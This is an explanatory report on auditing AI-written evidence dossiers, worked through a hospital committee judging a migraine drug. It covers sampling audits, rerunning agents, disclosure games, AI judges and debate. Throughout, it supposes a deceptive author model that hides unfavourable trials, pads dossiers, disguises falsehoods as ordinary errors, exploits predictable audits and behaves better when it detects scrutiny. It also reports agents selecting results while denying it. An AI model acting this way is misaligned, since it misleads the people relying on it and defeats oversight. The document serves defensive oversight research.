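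An agent's own account of its choices is much weaker evidence, even if the agent is honest. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents were sometimes highly selective about results while claiming that they weren't. In one test on real survey data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

A trustworthy log of one session doesn't show what happened in other sessions. Each agent in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so somebody could run 20 of them for about $34 and submit only the best report, with its genuine log. The committee should ask for a list of all the sessions on the account.

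A model can also select evidence without leaving any trace. If its training data included an unfavourable trial, it can avoid the search terms that would find that trial. The log would show an ordinary search, and only an independent search would find the trial.

### Running the agent again

When an AI did the analysis, an overseer can also test for selection by resetting the agent and running it on different data, which is impossible with a human researcher. Gunsilius and colleagues draw many random subsamples, each a tenth of the original data. They run the agent's chosen analysis on each subsample and sort the subsamples by whether the result looks at least as significant as the original. They then give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.

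Let a be the share of favourable subsamples on which it does so, b the share of the others, and p the original p-value. The corrected p-value is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If the agent ignores the results when choosing an analysis, it is equally likely to choose the same one again on favourable subsamples as on the others, and the p-value stays the same. In the simulated trials, GPT-6 Luna chose the same analysis again on about 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. At those rates, a p-value of .01 becomes about .25.

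The correction reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials, and from 97% to 5.9% on data from three published studies, in which Gunsilius and colleagues had made sure that the treatment had no effect. It also makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance.

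The method takes hundreds of runs and requires the original data, so the committee would probably have to ask the dossier's supplier to run it. It also doesn't correct for a person who kept rewriting the instructions until the result looked good. It wouldn't work on a deceptive model either, if the model could recognise a rerun and behave better than it did the first time.

### What silence tells a sceptical reader

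In theory, a reader can sometimes infer what an author left out without a search or log. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) models a salesman who may withhold information about a product, and shows that buyers will expect whatever is missing to be unfavourable.

Suppose the drug's manufacturer knows how many more attacks a month its drug prevents than the old one, and the committee considers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally likely. The manufacturer can prove the true number or stay silent, but it can't lie. If the committee took silence to mean the average, 2, a manufacturer with a 3 or a 4 would do better to publish. Silence would then mean 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1, so a manufacturer with a 2 would publish as well. That leaves 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, so a manufacturer with a 1 would also publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only a manufacturer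 with a 0 with nothing to gain by publishing, so the committee can treat silence as the worst possible news.

The argument depends on the committee knowing that the manufacturer has a result. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails in several later models when the reader doesn't know how much evidence the other side has and the other side can't prove that it has no more.

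Suppose there is a 50% chance that the manufacturer never ran the comparison. Silence may now be innocent, so the committee can't treat it as a 0. If manufacturers with a 0 or a 1 stay silent, the average benefit behind a silence is

(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.7 ≈ 1.6.

A manufacturer whose result is 1 looks better if it doesn't publish, while one whose result is 2 still prefers to publish. So even a fully sceptical committee that calculates correctly can be unable to tell manufacturers hiding bad results from those with no result.

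An author model is in much the same position, because it can always claim that it never found the unfavourable trial or that the dossier had no room for it. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) mentions the cost of disclosure as another reason unravelling can fail.

The kind of decision also matters. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies readers with only a few possible actions, who therefore can't respond to small changes in what they believe. Suppose the hospital will adopt the drug if it expects at least 2 fewer attacks a month. The manufacturer states truthfully that the drug prevents "one to three", and the committee assumes the middle of the range. The hospital then adopts the drug even if it prevents only 1, and a manufacturer whose drug prevents 3 gains nothing by being more precise. The committee can prevent this by announcing in advance that it will assume the lowest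 value in any range.

Milgrom also assumes that the committee can verify whatever the manufacturer discloses, which is often impossible with a long dossier. But the committee can use an independent log to check what the author model had. If the log shows that the model opened a trial, then the model did find it, and the committee can ask why the dossier leaves it out. If the committee gets no good answer, it can assume that the trial was left out because its results were unfavorable.

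## Deciding how many claims to check, and which

A support check takes about ten minutes, and investigating a source's origin or data can take hours. The hospital committee can't do all of this for 120 citations. In a sampling audit, it would check a random selection of citations and use the result to judge the whole dossier. This is a good way to detect widespread carelessness but is likely to miss a single false citation, so the committee also has to decide which claims to check in full.

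### The chance of missing every bad citation

Suppose a dossier has N citations, of which K are bad, and the committee checks n of them at random. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − K, n) of them contain no bad citation. The chance of missing all the bad ones is therefore

C(N − K, n) / C(N, n).

If six of the migraine dossier's 120 citations are bad, checking 20 will miss all six about 33% of the time. The table gives this probability for other numbers of bad citations, assuming the checker recognises every bad citation they examine.

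| Bad citations among the 120 | Chance that 20 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 114 |
| 2 | 31% | 93 |
| 6 | 67% | 47 |
| 12 | 90% | 26 |

Twenty checks take a little over three hours. If only one citation is bad, the committee would need 19 hours to be 95% sure of finding it, only one hour less than checking everything would take.

When the sample is a small part of the dossier, the formula is close to (1 − p)ⁿ, where p = K/N is the share of bad citations. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the committee needs 59 checks if p is 5% and 299 if p is 1%. These numbers are somewhat too high for a short dossier, so the table has 47 rather than 59 for six bad citations in 120. Financial auditors use almost the same number. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, gives an example in which 60 items without a fault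 are adequate evidence that the fault rate is no higher than 5%.

The formula also shows that if n checks find no bad citations, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Twenty clean checks give a bound of 15%. For a dossier of 120 citations, the exact formula gives a slightly lower bound, but twenty clean checks still can't rule out 15 bad citations, or one in eight.

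### Why a longer dossier needs more checks

An author can make a clean sample more likely by adding true but unimportant claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much this weakens the evidence. Let r be the probability, before the audit, that a document contains no false claims, and q the chance that a document with false claims passes. After a pass, the probability that the document is reliable is

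r / (r + (1 − r)q).

Suppose the migraine dossier's 40 claims include either no false ones or two, and the committee considers these equally likely. A dossier with two false claims would pass five random checks 76% of the time, so a pass raises the committee's confidence that every claim is true only from 50% to 57%. If the author model pads the dossier with 40 more true claims, a dossier with two false claims would pass 88% of the time, and a pass would raise that confidence only to 53%.

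Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these results on documents they assembled from claims already labelled true or false. The checks were random and never wrong, so the experiment tested the arithmetic, not how real audits perform. Padding mattered much less when the number of errors grew with the document. When 20% of the claims were false, a pass on five checks gave 82% confidence in a document of 10 claims and 76% in one of 80. This case fits a careless author, whose errors grow roughly in proportion to length, but a deceptive author may need only one or two false claims.

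How much confidence the committee needs depends on the stakes. If relying on a good dossier brings a benefit V and relying on a bad one does harm H, the committee should accept a dossier only if its probability of being reliable is at least H / (V + H). If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%, and the committee would have to check 20 of the 40 claims. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and it would have to check 27. For a dossier of 80 claims, these numbers rise to 40 and 53. Bańka and Chudziak recommend either scaling the number of checks with the number of claims or limiting the document's length. The committee could set a length limit when it commissions the dossier.

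### Checks that miss bad citations

If a check has sensitivity s, a randomly chosen citation reveals a fault with probability ps, so the chance of finding nothing is about

(1 − ps)ⁿ.

At p = 5% and s = 50%, the committee needs 119 checks instead of 59. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on planning reviews of the records that AI agents leave, gives the same number and warns that ruling out very low error rates takes an extremely large sample. In the migraine dossier with six bad citations, the exact number of checks doubles from 47 to 94. If only one citation is bad, a check with 50% sensitivity misses it half the time even if the committee checks all 120. These figures assume that a person reviews every flag, so a false alarm doesn't count as a find.

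At a sensitivity of zero, the formula gives 1 for any n, so no sample is large enough. A support check has a sensitivity close to zero when the dossier accurately cites fabricated sources, and a carefully made fake may pass the statistical tests as well. Auditors call the risk of missing such faults nonsampling risk, because it remains even if they examine every item. The PCAOB also points out that sampling the items in a company's books can't reveal items the company left out. Similarly, sampling the claims in a dossier can't reveal trials it omits. The committee needs a different kind of check for these faults.

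### Allowing for honest mistakes

Rejecting a dossier after one bad citation would be too strict. Human medical authors seriously misrepresent their sources in about 8% of citations, and at that rate checking 20 random citations would find at least one serious error 81% of the time. The committee can instead ask whether the dossier has more errors than an ordinary author would make.

In a sample of 50 citations, a rate of 8% would produce four serious errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance of seven or more is 10%, and of eight or more, 4.4%. To wrongly suspect fewer than 5% of ordinary authors, a committee should set its threshold at eight. This test would catch an author with an error rate of 20% about 81% of the time, but one with a rate of 12% only 25% of the time. Errors in AI dossiers often share a cause, so an honest dossier may reach the threshold more than 4.4% of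 the time.

The threshold also depends heavily on the baseline error rate. Baethge and Jergas estimate that the rate of serious errors in a new study could plausibly be from 2% to 26%.

| Baseline rate of serious errors | Expected errors in 50 checks | Threshold for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 4 |
| 8% | 4 | 8 |
| 26% | 13 | 19 |

The committee should choose a baseline error rate before it draws the sample, preferably from audits of earlier dossiers by the same author model. It should define a serious error as the baseline study does. Passing the test shows only that a dossier is no worse than usual. If the model's usual error rate is 26%, a dossier that passes may still be too unreliable to use.

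An allowance for errors doesn't make sense for decisive claims. If the trial behind the main claim tested a different drug, the conclusion fails even if the other 119 citations are correct.

### Finding the decisive claims

The committee can find the decisive claims by asking, for each claim, whether the conclusion would still follow without it. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking AI research reports, uses the same idea to rate claims on a five-point scale. The top level is for "backbone" claims, whose removal would break the report's logic. Removing a claim one level down would substantially weaken the argument, but the main conclusion would still hold. The bottom level is for claims whose removal would make the report clearer.

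Even a long report usually has few decisive claims. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) prompts a model to extract the main conclusions that answer a report's question and to expect three to seven of them. The migraine dossier might have four: that the new drug prevents more attacks than the current one, that it has no more serious side effects, that the hospital can afford it, and that the trial patients resemble the hospital's own.

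The removal test can miss decisive claims. Suppose the dossier contains two claims that the drug works, each based on its own trial. Removing either one leaves the other, so neither seems decisive, but the conclusion fails if both are false. The committee should therefore also remove claims in groups, especially if they share an origin. The test can also miss a claim that the dossier relies on but never states, such as the assumption that the trial patients resemble the hospital's. The committee has to write such claims down before it can test them.

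A third difficulty is that deleting a claim can hide how much the case depends on it. If the committee deletes the claim that serious side effects are no more common with the drug, the dossier may still seem convincing because it no longer covers side effects. But if the committee supposes the claim is false, the case for the drug collapses. It is therefore better to ask, for each claim, whether the case would hold without it and whether it would hold if the claim were false. A second AI model could suggest a list of claims to check, but the author model shouldn't have the final say on it, since a deceptive author would want the committee to overlook the claim it had falsified.

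Financial auditors do something similar. According to the PCAOB, an auditor should individually examine every item for which any risk of missing an error is unacceptable, such as one that could by itself push the accounts past the tolerable level of error, and sample only from the rest. If each of the four decisive claims has three citations, the committee can finish the support checks on all 12 in two hours and use the time saved to check provenance and data. If one of those 12 citations is bad, 20 random checks across the whole dossier have a 17% chance of catching it. Checking all 12 raises that chance to the full sensitivity of the check.

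### Weighting the rest by importance

The other 108 citations are not equally important either. Auditors often make an item's chance of selection proportional to its size, so that an invoice for €10,000 is ten times as likely to be selected as one for €1,000. Claims in a dossier have no such amounts, but the committee can weight each claim by how much the conclusion would weaken if that claim were false.

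Suppose 24 of the 108 citations support more important claims and get a weight of 3, and the other 84 get a weight of 1. The total weight is 156. With 20 checks, each important citation has a 20 × 3/156 = 38% chance of being selected, and each minor one has a 13% chance. In an unweighted sample, every citation would have a 19% chance. Weighting about doubles the committee's chance of checking any given bad citation that supports an important claim, but the committee will miss more of the bad minor ones.

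The committee can't read the dossier's error rate directly from a weighted sample. For example, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) oversampled the machine-translated passages of Pali texts that seemed most likely to contain errors. A panel of AI models found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 riskiest passages and 6.9% of the whole sample. Corrected for the oversampling, the estimated rate for the full collection was 2.9%.

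To make the same correction, the committee counts each error as 1 divided by that citation's chance of selection. In the migraine example, a bad citation counts as 2.6 if it came from the important group and 7.8 if it came from the minor group. If the committee finds two bad citations in the important group and one in the minor group, it estimates that 2 × 2.6 + 7.8 = 13 of the 108 citations are bad. That is 12%, compared with 15% of the sample. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only three errors.

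*DeepFact* chose which claims its experts would check by importance and risk. In its example, 40% of the sample comes from the most important level, 35% from the second, 20% from the third, 5% from the fourth and none from the last. Within each level, claims that an automatic checker has marked as unsupported are more likely to be chosen. This uses experts' time well, but it has two drawbacks for an overseer who suspects deception. A false claim that the checker accepts becomes less likely to reach an expert, and a decisive claim that somebody wrongly rates as irrelevant can't enter the sample at all. The PCAOB requires that every item have some chance of selection, which is a sensible rule for dossiers too.

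An AI checker can also examine every citation before people check a sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes such a design, with cheap AI ratings for every item and expensive human ratings for a carefully chosen subset. *DeepFact* puts the cost of its AI checker at $1.16 a claim, or $0.21 a claim when it checks ten together, so a first pass over the dossier's 40 claims would cost about $8 to $46.

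The human sample must include citations that the AI accepted. In the earlier example of a support check with 80% sensitivity, the check flagged 26 of the 120 citations and accepted 94, four of which were bad. If the committee reads only the 26 flagged citations, it will miss those four. If it also reads 20 of the 94 at random, it has a 62% chance of finding at least one of them, and for each one it finds, the sample suggests four or five bad citations among the 94.

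### An author that expects an audit

A random sample protects against a deceptive author only if the author can't predict it. Suppose a dossier has 120 citations and the committee always checks the first 20. If the author model has learned this from earlier dossiers, it can put a false citation among the other 100. The chance of finding that citation is then zero, compared with 17% for a random sample of 20. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits of AI systems because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

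The committee should save a final copy of the dossier that nobody can change, number the citations, and only then draw the sample, using dice or a random number generator that the author model can't influence. If the model can still edit the dossier after the draw, it can correct the chosen citations and leave the others as they are. The committee should draw a new sample whenever the dossier is revised.

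An audit can also discourage deception. Suppose an author gains G, compared with writing an honest dossier, if a falsehood goes undetected, and loses L if the committee detects it. If the chance of detection is d, the expected gain from the falsehood is (1 − d)G − dL. This is negative when

d > G / (G + L).

If the author would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, the risk of detection must be above 50% to deter it. If the loss is nine times the gain, a risk above 10% is enough. If the author loses nothing when caught, even near-certain detection won't deter it.

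If the migraine dossier contains one false citation, 20 random checks with a sensitivity of 80% give a d of 13%, so the audit deters the author only if the loss is more than 6.5 times the gain. If the committee checks every citation behind a decisive claim, d rises to 80% for those citations, and a loss of just over a quarter of the gain is enough. This is another reason to weight the sample by importance, because the author gains most from falsifying the claims that matter most.

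Only detections that lead to the loss count towards d. If the committee finds a false citation but mistakes it for one of the ordinary 8%, the author loses little. A deceptive author would therefore try to make its falsehoods look like common mistakes, such as a missing condition. This is less of a problem for decisive claims, because the committee investigates every mismatch there.

### What a model could lose

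For a human expert, L might be a job or a reputation. It is less clear what L would be for an AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't value money or personal freedom by default, so fines and imprisonment may not deter them, and some may also be indifferent to reputation. Giving them such values could backfire, because an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a legal form called the A-corp, through which AIs could hold assets that courts could confiscate. This would give an AI something to lose only if it cared about keeping those assets.

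A training penalty can work even if the model doesn't care about anything. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the economics of crime to a model and its auditor, and use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more or less likely. In their version, the model keeps its gain even when caught, so the condition for deterrence becomes d > G/L, where d is the chance of being caught, G is the gain and L is the penalty. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no amount of auditing can deter the model.

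They also show that heavier penalties can weaken auditing. If a penalty makes the model behave well, the auditor finds few faults, and checking no longer seems worth the cost. Auditing then declines, and the model can again gain by misbehaving. At the point where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, doubling the penalty halves the amount of auditing but leaves the rate of misbehaviour unchanged, because that rate depends only on the auditor's own rewards and costs. A hospital can avoid this by fixing the number of checks in its rules, rather than leaving a busy committee to decide, after a year of clean dossiers, whether an audit is worthwhile.

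Agarwal and colleagues instead kept adjusting the rewards while they trained a small programming model and its auditor together, which cut the model's hallucinations by as much as 52%. Programs are easier to test than dossiers, so the result may not carry over. The hospital also doesn't train the model, so a fault it finds can lead to a training penalty only if it reports the fault and the developer acts on the report. Even then, if developers penalise the model only for falsehoods that somebody catches, it might learn to produce falsehoods that are harder to detect.

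It may be most practical to penalize the company that supplies the model. The hospital can refuse to pay for a deceptive dossier and cancel the contract, which gives the company a reason to fix the model. But the threat has to be believable. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that people will impose a sanction only if doing so harms them less than holding back would. A hospital that can no longer write its dossiers without the model may forgive the deception, and if the model or company can predict this, the threat will do little to deter it.

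The committee usually won't know G or L. L could also be close to zero, since a deceptive model might be trying to influence only one decision, regardless of its later reputation. For decisive claims, the committee should therefore plan to catch a falsehood rather than rely on deterrence.

### When the committee can verify only one thing

Investigating one trial takes weeks, so it is sometimes impossible to check even the decisive claims in full. Glazer and Rubinstein study a listener in this position in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004). A speaker knows all the facts and wants the listener to say yes whatever the facts are. The listener can verify only one fact and can punish a lie only by saying no.

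Suppose three trials have tested the migraine drug, and the hospital should adopt it only if at least two of them are sound. Each trial has a 50% chance of being sound, independently of the others, and the committee has time to investigate one. If the committee chooses the trial itself, then adopts the drug if that trial is sound and rejects it otherwise, it makes the wrong decision 25% of the time.

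The committee does better if it first asks the author model to name two sound trials, then tosses a coin to decide which of the two to investigate. If at least two trials are sound, the model can name two of them and the committee always adopts the drug. If none is sound, the committee never adopts it. The committee errs only when exactly one trial is sound, which happens three times in eight. The model then has to name an unsound trial alongside the sound one, and half the time the coin picks the sound one, so the committee wrongly adopts the drug. The error rate is therefore 3/16, or about 19%, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better. The best rule without a coin toss is wrong 25% of the time.

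The coin toss helps because the model has to commit to its claims without information about which trial the committee will investigate. But it can't remove all errors. Suppose a drug deserves adoption only if it is both effective and safe, and the committee can verify only one of these. The model can make the same claims for a drug that is effective but dangerous, or safe but useless, as for a good drug, and each of these bad drugs passes one of the two possible checks. Glazer and Rubinstein show that under any rule, the error probabilities for the three kinds of drug must add up to at least 1.

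If a share δ of drugs deserve adoption, rejecting all of them is wrong in a share δ of cases, and verifying one of the two facts at random is wrong in at most (1 − δ)/2. By choosing whichever rule has the lower bound, the listener can always keep its error rate to 1/3 or less. The listener also doesn't have to commit to the best rule in advance, because the speaker has a best strategy under which following that rule is in the listener's own interest when the time comes.

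Letting the model choose which claim to prove can work better than checking one at random. Suppose a drug gets two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and deserves adoption if they add up to at least 1. If the committee verifies one score at random, its error rate is 25%. If it lets the model choose which score to prove, but requires that score to be at least 2/3, the error rate falls to 17%. This works because a very high score on one measure is good evidence that the total is at least 1. It wouldn't work where each requirement is essential, as safety is.

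Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, study a speaker whose payoff rises gradually with the listener's opinion instead of depending on a yes-or-no decision. They find that a listener who verifies one randomly chosen fact can often learn everything the speaker knows. This works, for example, when good news on one point is worth less to the speaker if the other points are already good, but it is impossible when such news is always worth more. A drug's effectiveness and safety probably fit the second case, since proof that the drug works is worth little to its maker if the hospital thinks it is dangerous.

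Both models assume that verification is never wrong. A committee that follows the coin-toss rule but verifies a trial only by reading its report would accept any well-made forgery.

### After a failed check

When a check fails, the committee first has to determine what kind of fault it has found. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of each error, and notes that fraud ordinarily calls for a broader response than a mistake. A wrong number of patients may be a slip, but an invented trial that supports the conclusion raises doubts about everything else the author supplied.

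If two of 20 randomly chosen citations are bad, the best estimate for the whole dossier is 12 of 120, so correcting those two leaves about ten bad citations among the 100 that nobody has checked. The AUASB, which sets auditing standards in Australia, uses the term "anomaly" only for an error that is demonstrably not representative of the rest. The committee should require the same kind of proof before treating a failure as a one-off, such as evidence that it came from a single corrupted file that no other claim relied on.

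The committee also needs a rule for citations it can't check, such as a paywalled paper that nobody can get. Under the PCAOB's approach, auditors testing a company's controls ordinarily count an item they can't examine as a failure. When they test amounts, they can leave such items unexamined if counting them all as wrong wouldn't change the verdict. The committee could adopt both rules. Without a rule, an author could protect a false claim by citing an inaccessible source.

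If the errors look honest and their number is close to the threshold, the committee can extend the sample. It should decide in advance how far to extend it, and count the old results together with the new ones. Suppose instead that the committee draws a new sample of 20 from the full list after each failure, and accepts the dossier as soon as one sample is clean. If six of the 120 citations are bad, the dossier has a 33% chance of passing on the first sample and a 69% chance of passing within three. The committee can also look for related errors by checking other claims that rely on the same source or came from the same stage of the agent's work.

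If the committee finds a manufactured source, or several serious misquotations that all favour the conclusion, rejecting the dossier is usually safer than repairing it. The committee would then start again with a different author model and different search tools, though it may not need to repeat work it has verified itself. The threat of a loss also has no force unless the committee is willing to reject dossiers.

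When there is no time to start again, the committee can instead delete every claim that failed a check and every decisive claim it hasn't verified, then ask whether the recommendation still follows from what remains. Errors in the background sections may not matter if the committee has confirmed the drug's benefit, safety, cost and relevance to its own patients. If any of those four is unconfirmed, the committee doesn't yet have a case for the drug, no matter how many of the other citations are sound.

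## How reliable the checkers are

A person or an AI model has to judge the result of each check the committee chooses. The sampling calculations use a fixed number for that judge's sensitivity, but sensitivity can fall when the judge expects the dossier to be right.

### People who already know the answer

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisors. One obstacle is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and give it too much weight. Committee members who know the author model is usually right will tend to believe it this time too.

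In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on this problem. They asked participants hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so that few would already know the answers. The AI's answer was right three times in four, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed each one with an older OpenAI model, and answered again. Before the conversation, half also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

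| Experiment | What participants had | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Their own guess | 55% |
| First | A conversation with the AI | 69% |
| First | Arguments for both answers, then a conversation | 73% |
| Second | The AI's answer and web research | 74% |
| Second | The same, plus the AI's research questions | 73% |
| Second | Web research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Both | Always accepting the AI's answer | 75% |

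No group did better than it would have by accepting every answer. In the second experiment, research also made participants more confident in the AI's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. A committee member could make the same mistake by confirming that the migraine trial took place at the named hospital with the stated number of patients, and then feeling surer that the drug works.

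Reading arguments for both answers didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did when the AI was wrong. People who read the arguments were also harder to sway. Talking with the AI typically multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 3, compared with 5 for people who hadn't read them.

The list of research questions reduced accuracy from 74% to 72% in the first wave of the second experiment. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants could earn $15 for each correct answer and take longer, but that wave had only 39 people. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI's research questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

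In the first experiment, participants gave the right answer in 72 cases where the AI had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, the AI argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model that is consistently mistaken.

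AI help works better when the person has knowledge the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the AI for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. That benefit shrinks as models' knowledge grows. A neurologist on the committee may still have knowledge the model lacks about which patients the hospital treats, but a member who has never seen the trial's statistical method has no such advantage in checking it.

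One precaution is to hide the dossier's claim from the person checking it. A colleague could read the trial report and write down what it found, and in which patients, before seeing the dossier's sentence. Auditors use blank confirmation forms for the same reason. This may not make the colleague more accurate, since the ten people who never saw the AI's answer did no better on average. But the dossier wouldn't influence the colleague's mistakes, so the committee could use disagreements between the two to decide which claims to examine.

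### AI judges that override their own evidence

AI judges can read every citation, but they too may ignore contrary evidence when they reach a verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied how AI judges rate claims that have evidence both for and against them. The judges could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". Xu calls it a cherry-pick override when a judge answers "supported" or "refuted" even though the evidence conflicts.

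One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but not for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

Xu then gave four newer models 150 conflicting claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, along with the evidence for both sides. In a second test, each model listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with the list in view.

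| Judge | One-sided verdicts | One-sided verdicts after listing the evidence | Of these, judge had listed opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

Listing the evidence helped three of the four judges, but many one-sided verdicts remained, and about half of those contradicted evidence in the judge's own list. With the list, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts but wrongly labelled 11 more claims as conflicting when the evidence favoured one side.

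Detailed instructions made one-sided verdicts much less common. The prompt behind these figures described conflicting evidence in detail and gave three examples. When Xu only named the four verdicts and defined each in a few words, the share of one-sided verdicts rose to between 59% and 64%. A confidence threshold was much less useful, because 24 of the panel's 28 one-sided verdicts had an average confidence above 85%.

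These rates measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, some of which may be wrong. Two people who reviewed 20 of the claims agreed on the verdict for only 10, and they never both wanted to leave the same claim as conflicting. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of the evidence.

The committee should ask an AI judge for its list of evidence as well as its verdict. A person should read any evidence the judge lists against a decisive claim, even if the verdict is "supported". In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) likewise found that AI reviewers often accepted fabricated papers whose integrity they had questioned. Therefore, once a checker raises a serious concern about a decisive claim, the committee must not accept the claim until a named person has resolved the concern and recorded their reasons.

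In Xu's tests, a separate AI check for conflicting evidence flagged 13 of the panel's 28 one-sided verdicts, but it also wrongly flagged 21 of 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way. Binding flags take time to resolve, so the committee can handle this rate of false alarms more easily on four decisive claims than on all 40.

### When the checker resembles the author

A second AI checker helps less if it tends to miss the same things as the first. Suppose each checker misses a share m of the bad citations, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

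m² + ρm(1 − m).

If the migraine dossier has 20 bad citations and each checker misses 20% of them, one checker misses 4. Two checkers would both miss an average of 0.8 if their errors were independent, but 2.4 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. If they missed exactly the same citations, the second checker would add nothing.

Xu's panel of two Claude models and one OpenAI model decided by majority vote. Of the 27 mistaken one-sided verdicts for which all three votes were available, 14 were unanimous, so no voting rule could have corrected them. In the other 13, two models outvoted one that had declined to take a side. Treating a single "conflicting" vote as decisive cut the panel's rate of mistaken one-sided verdicts from 19% to 10%, but it also cut accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%.

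A checker that resembles the author model may repeat its mistakes. If the author misread a condition in the trial report, a copy of it may well misread it too, so a sensitivity measured on other authors' mistakes may overstate how many of this author's mistakes the checker catches. A fresh session may still help, even with the same model, because models can reject a false document when asked about it directly and yet rely on it during research.

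An AI judge might also favour text written by the same model. Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported that AI judges prefer their own answers, but *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found no clear sign of this when models judged arguments by other copies of themselves. It did find that judges favoured longer arguments, and that some verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. An overseer can test for this order effect by running each comparison in both orders. It is also safer to use a checker from a different company, in case models from the same company share blind spots.

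### Debate and consultancy

A second model can also expose a model's mistakes by arguing against it. In debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. In consultancy, a single model defends one answer and the judge questions it. A committee that asks the author model to justify its dossier is using a form of consultancy.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can attack it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when people did the arguing, but the study found no such benefit with AI debaters.

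Khan and colleagues did find a benefit with AI debaters a year later. Their models argued for three rounds about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The consultants defended the wrong answer half the time.

| Arrangement | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The human judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, human judges had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. They couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding contrary evidence or there was none. A committee that asks the author model whether any trials contradict its conclusion has the same problem. In debates, wrong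 verdicts were most often caused by poor quotations chosen by the debater defending the right answer, so debate needs an opponent that can find good evidence.

Software compared each quotation with the story and marked whether it matched. Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only verified quotations, but AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones. The researchers revised their prompts to reduce this. A committee could avoid the problem by deleting unverified quotations before the judge sees them.

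These results come from 2023 and 2024 models, and they may overstate debate's advantage because the consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real author model usually defends the answer it thinks is right, so it would be a better consultant. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) let AI consultants choose their own answers, debate had no consistent overall advantage for weak AI judges, although it still helped when the consultant was wrong. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did by consulting a strong model that chose its own answer.

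Engels and colleagues (2025) varied the ability of the models in debates and found that stronger judges won more often, while making the debaters stronger had no effect. This would be encouraging if it held for harder problems, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

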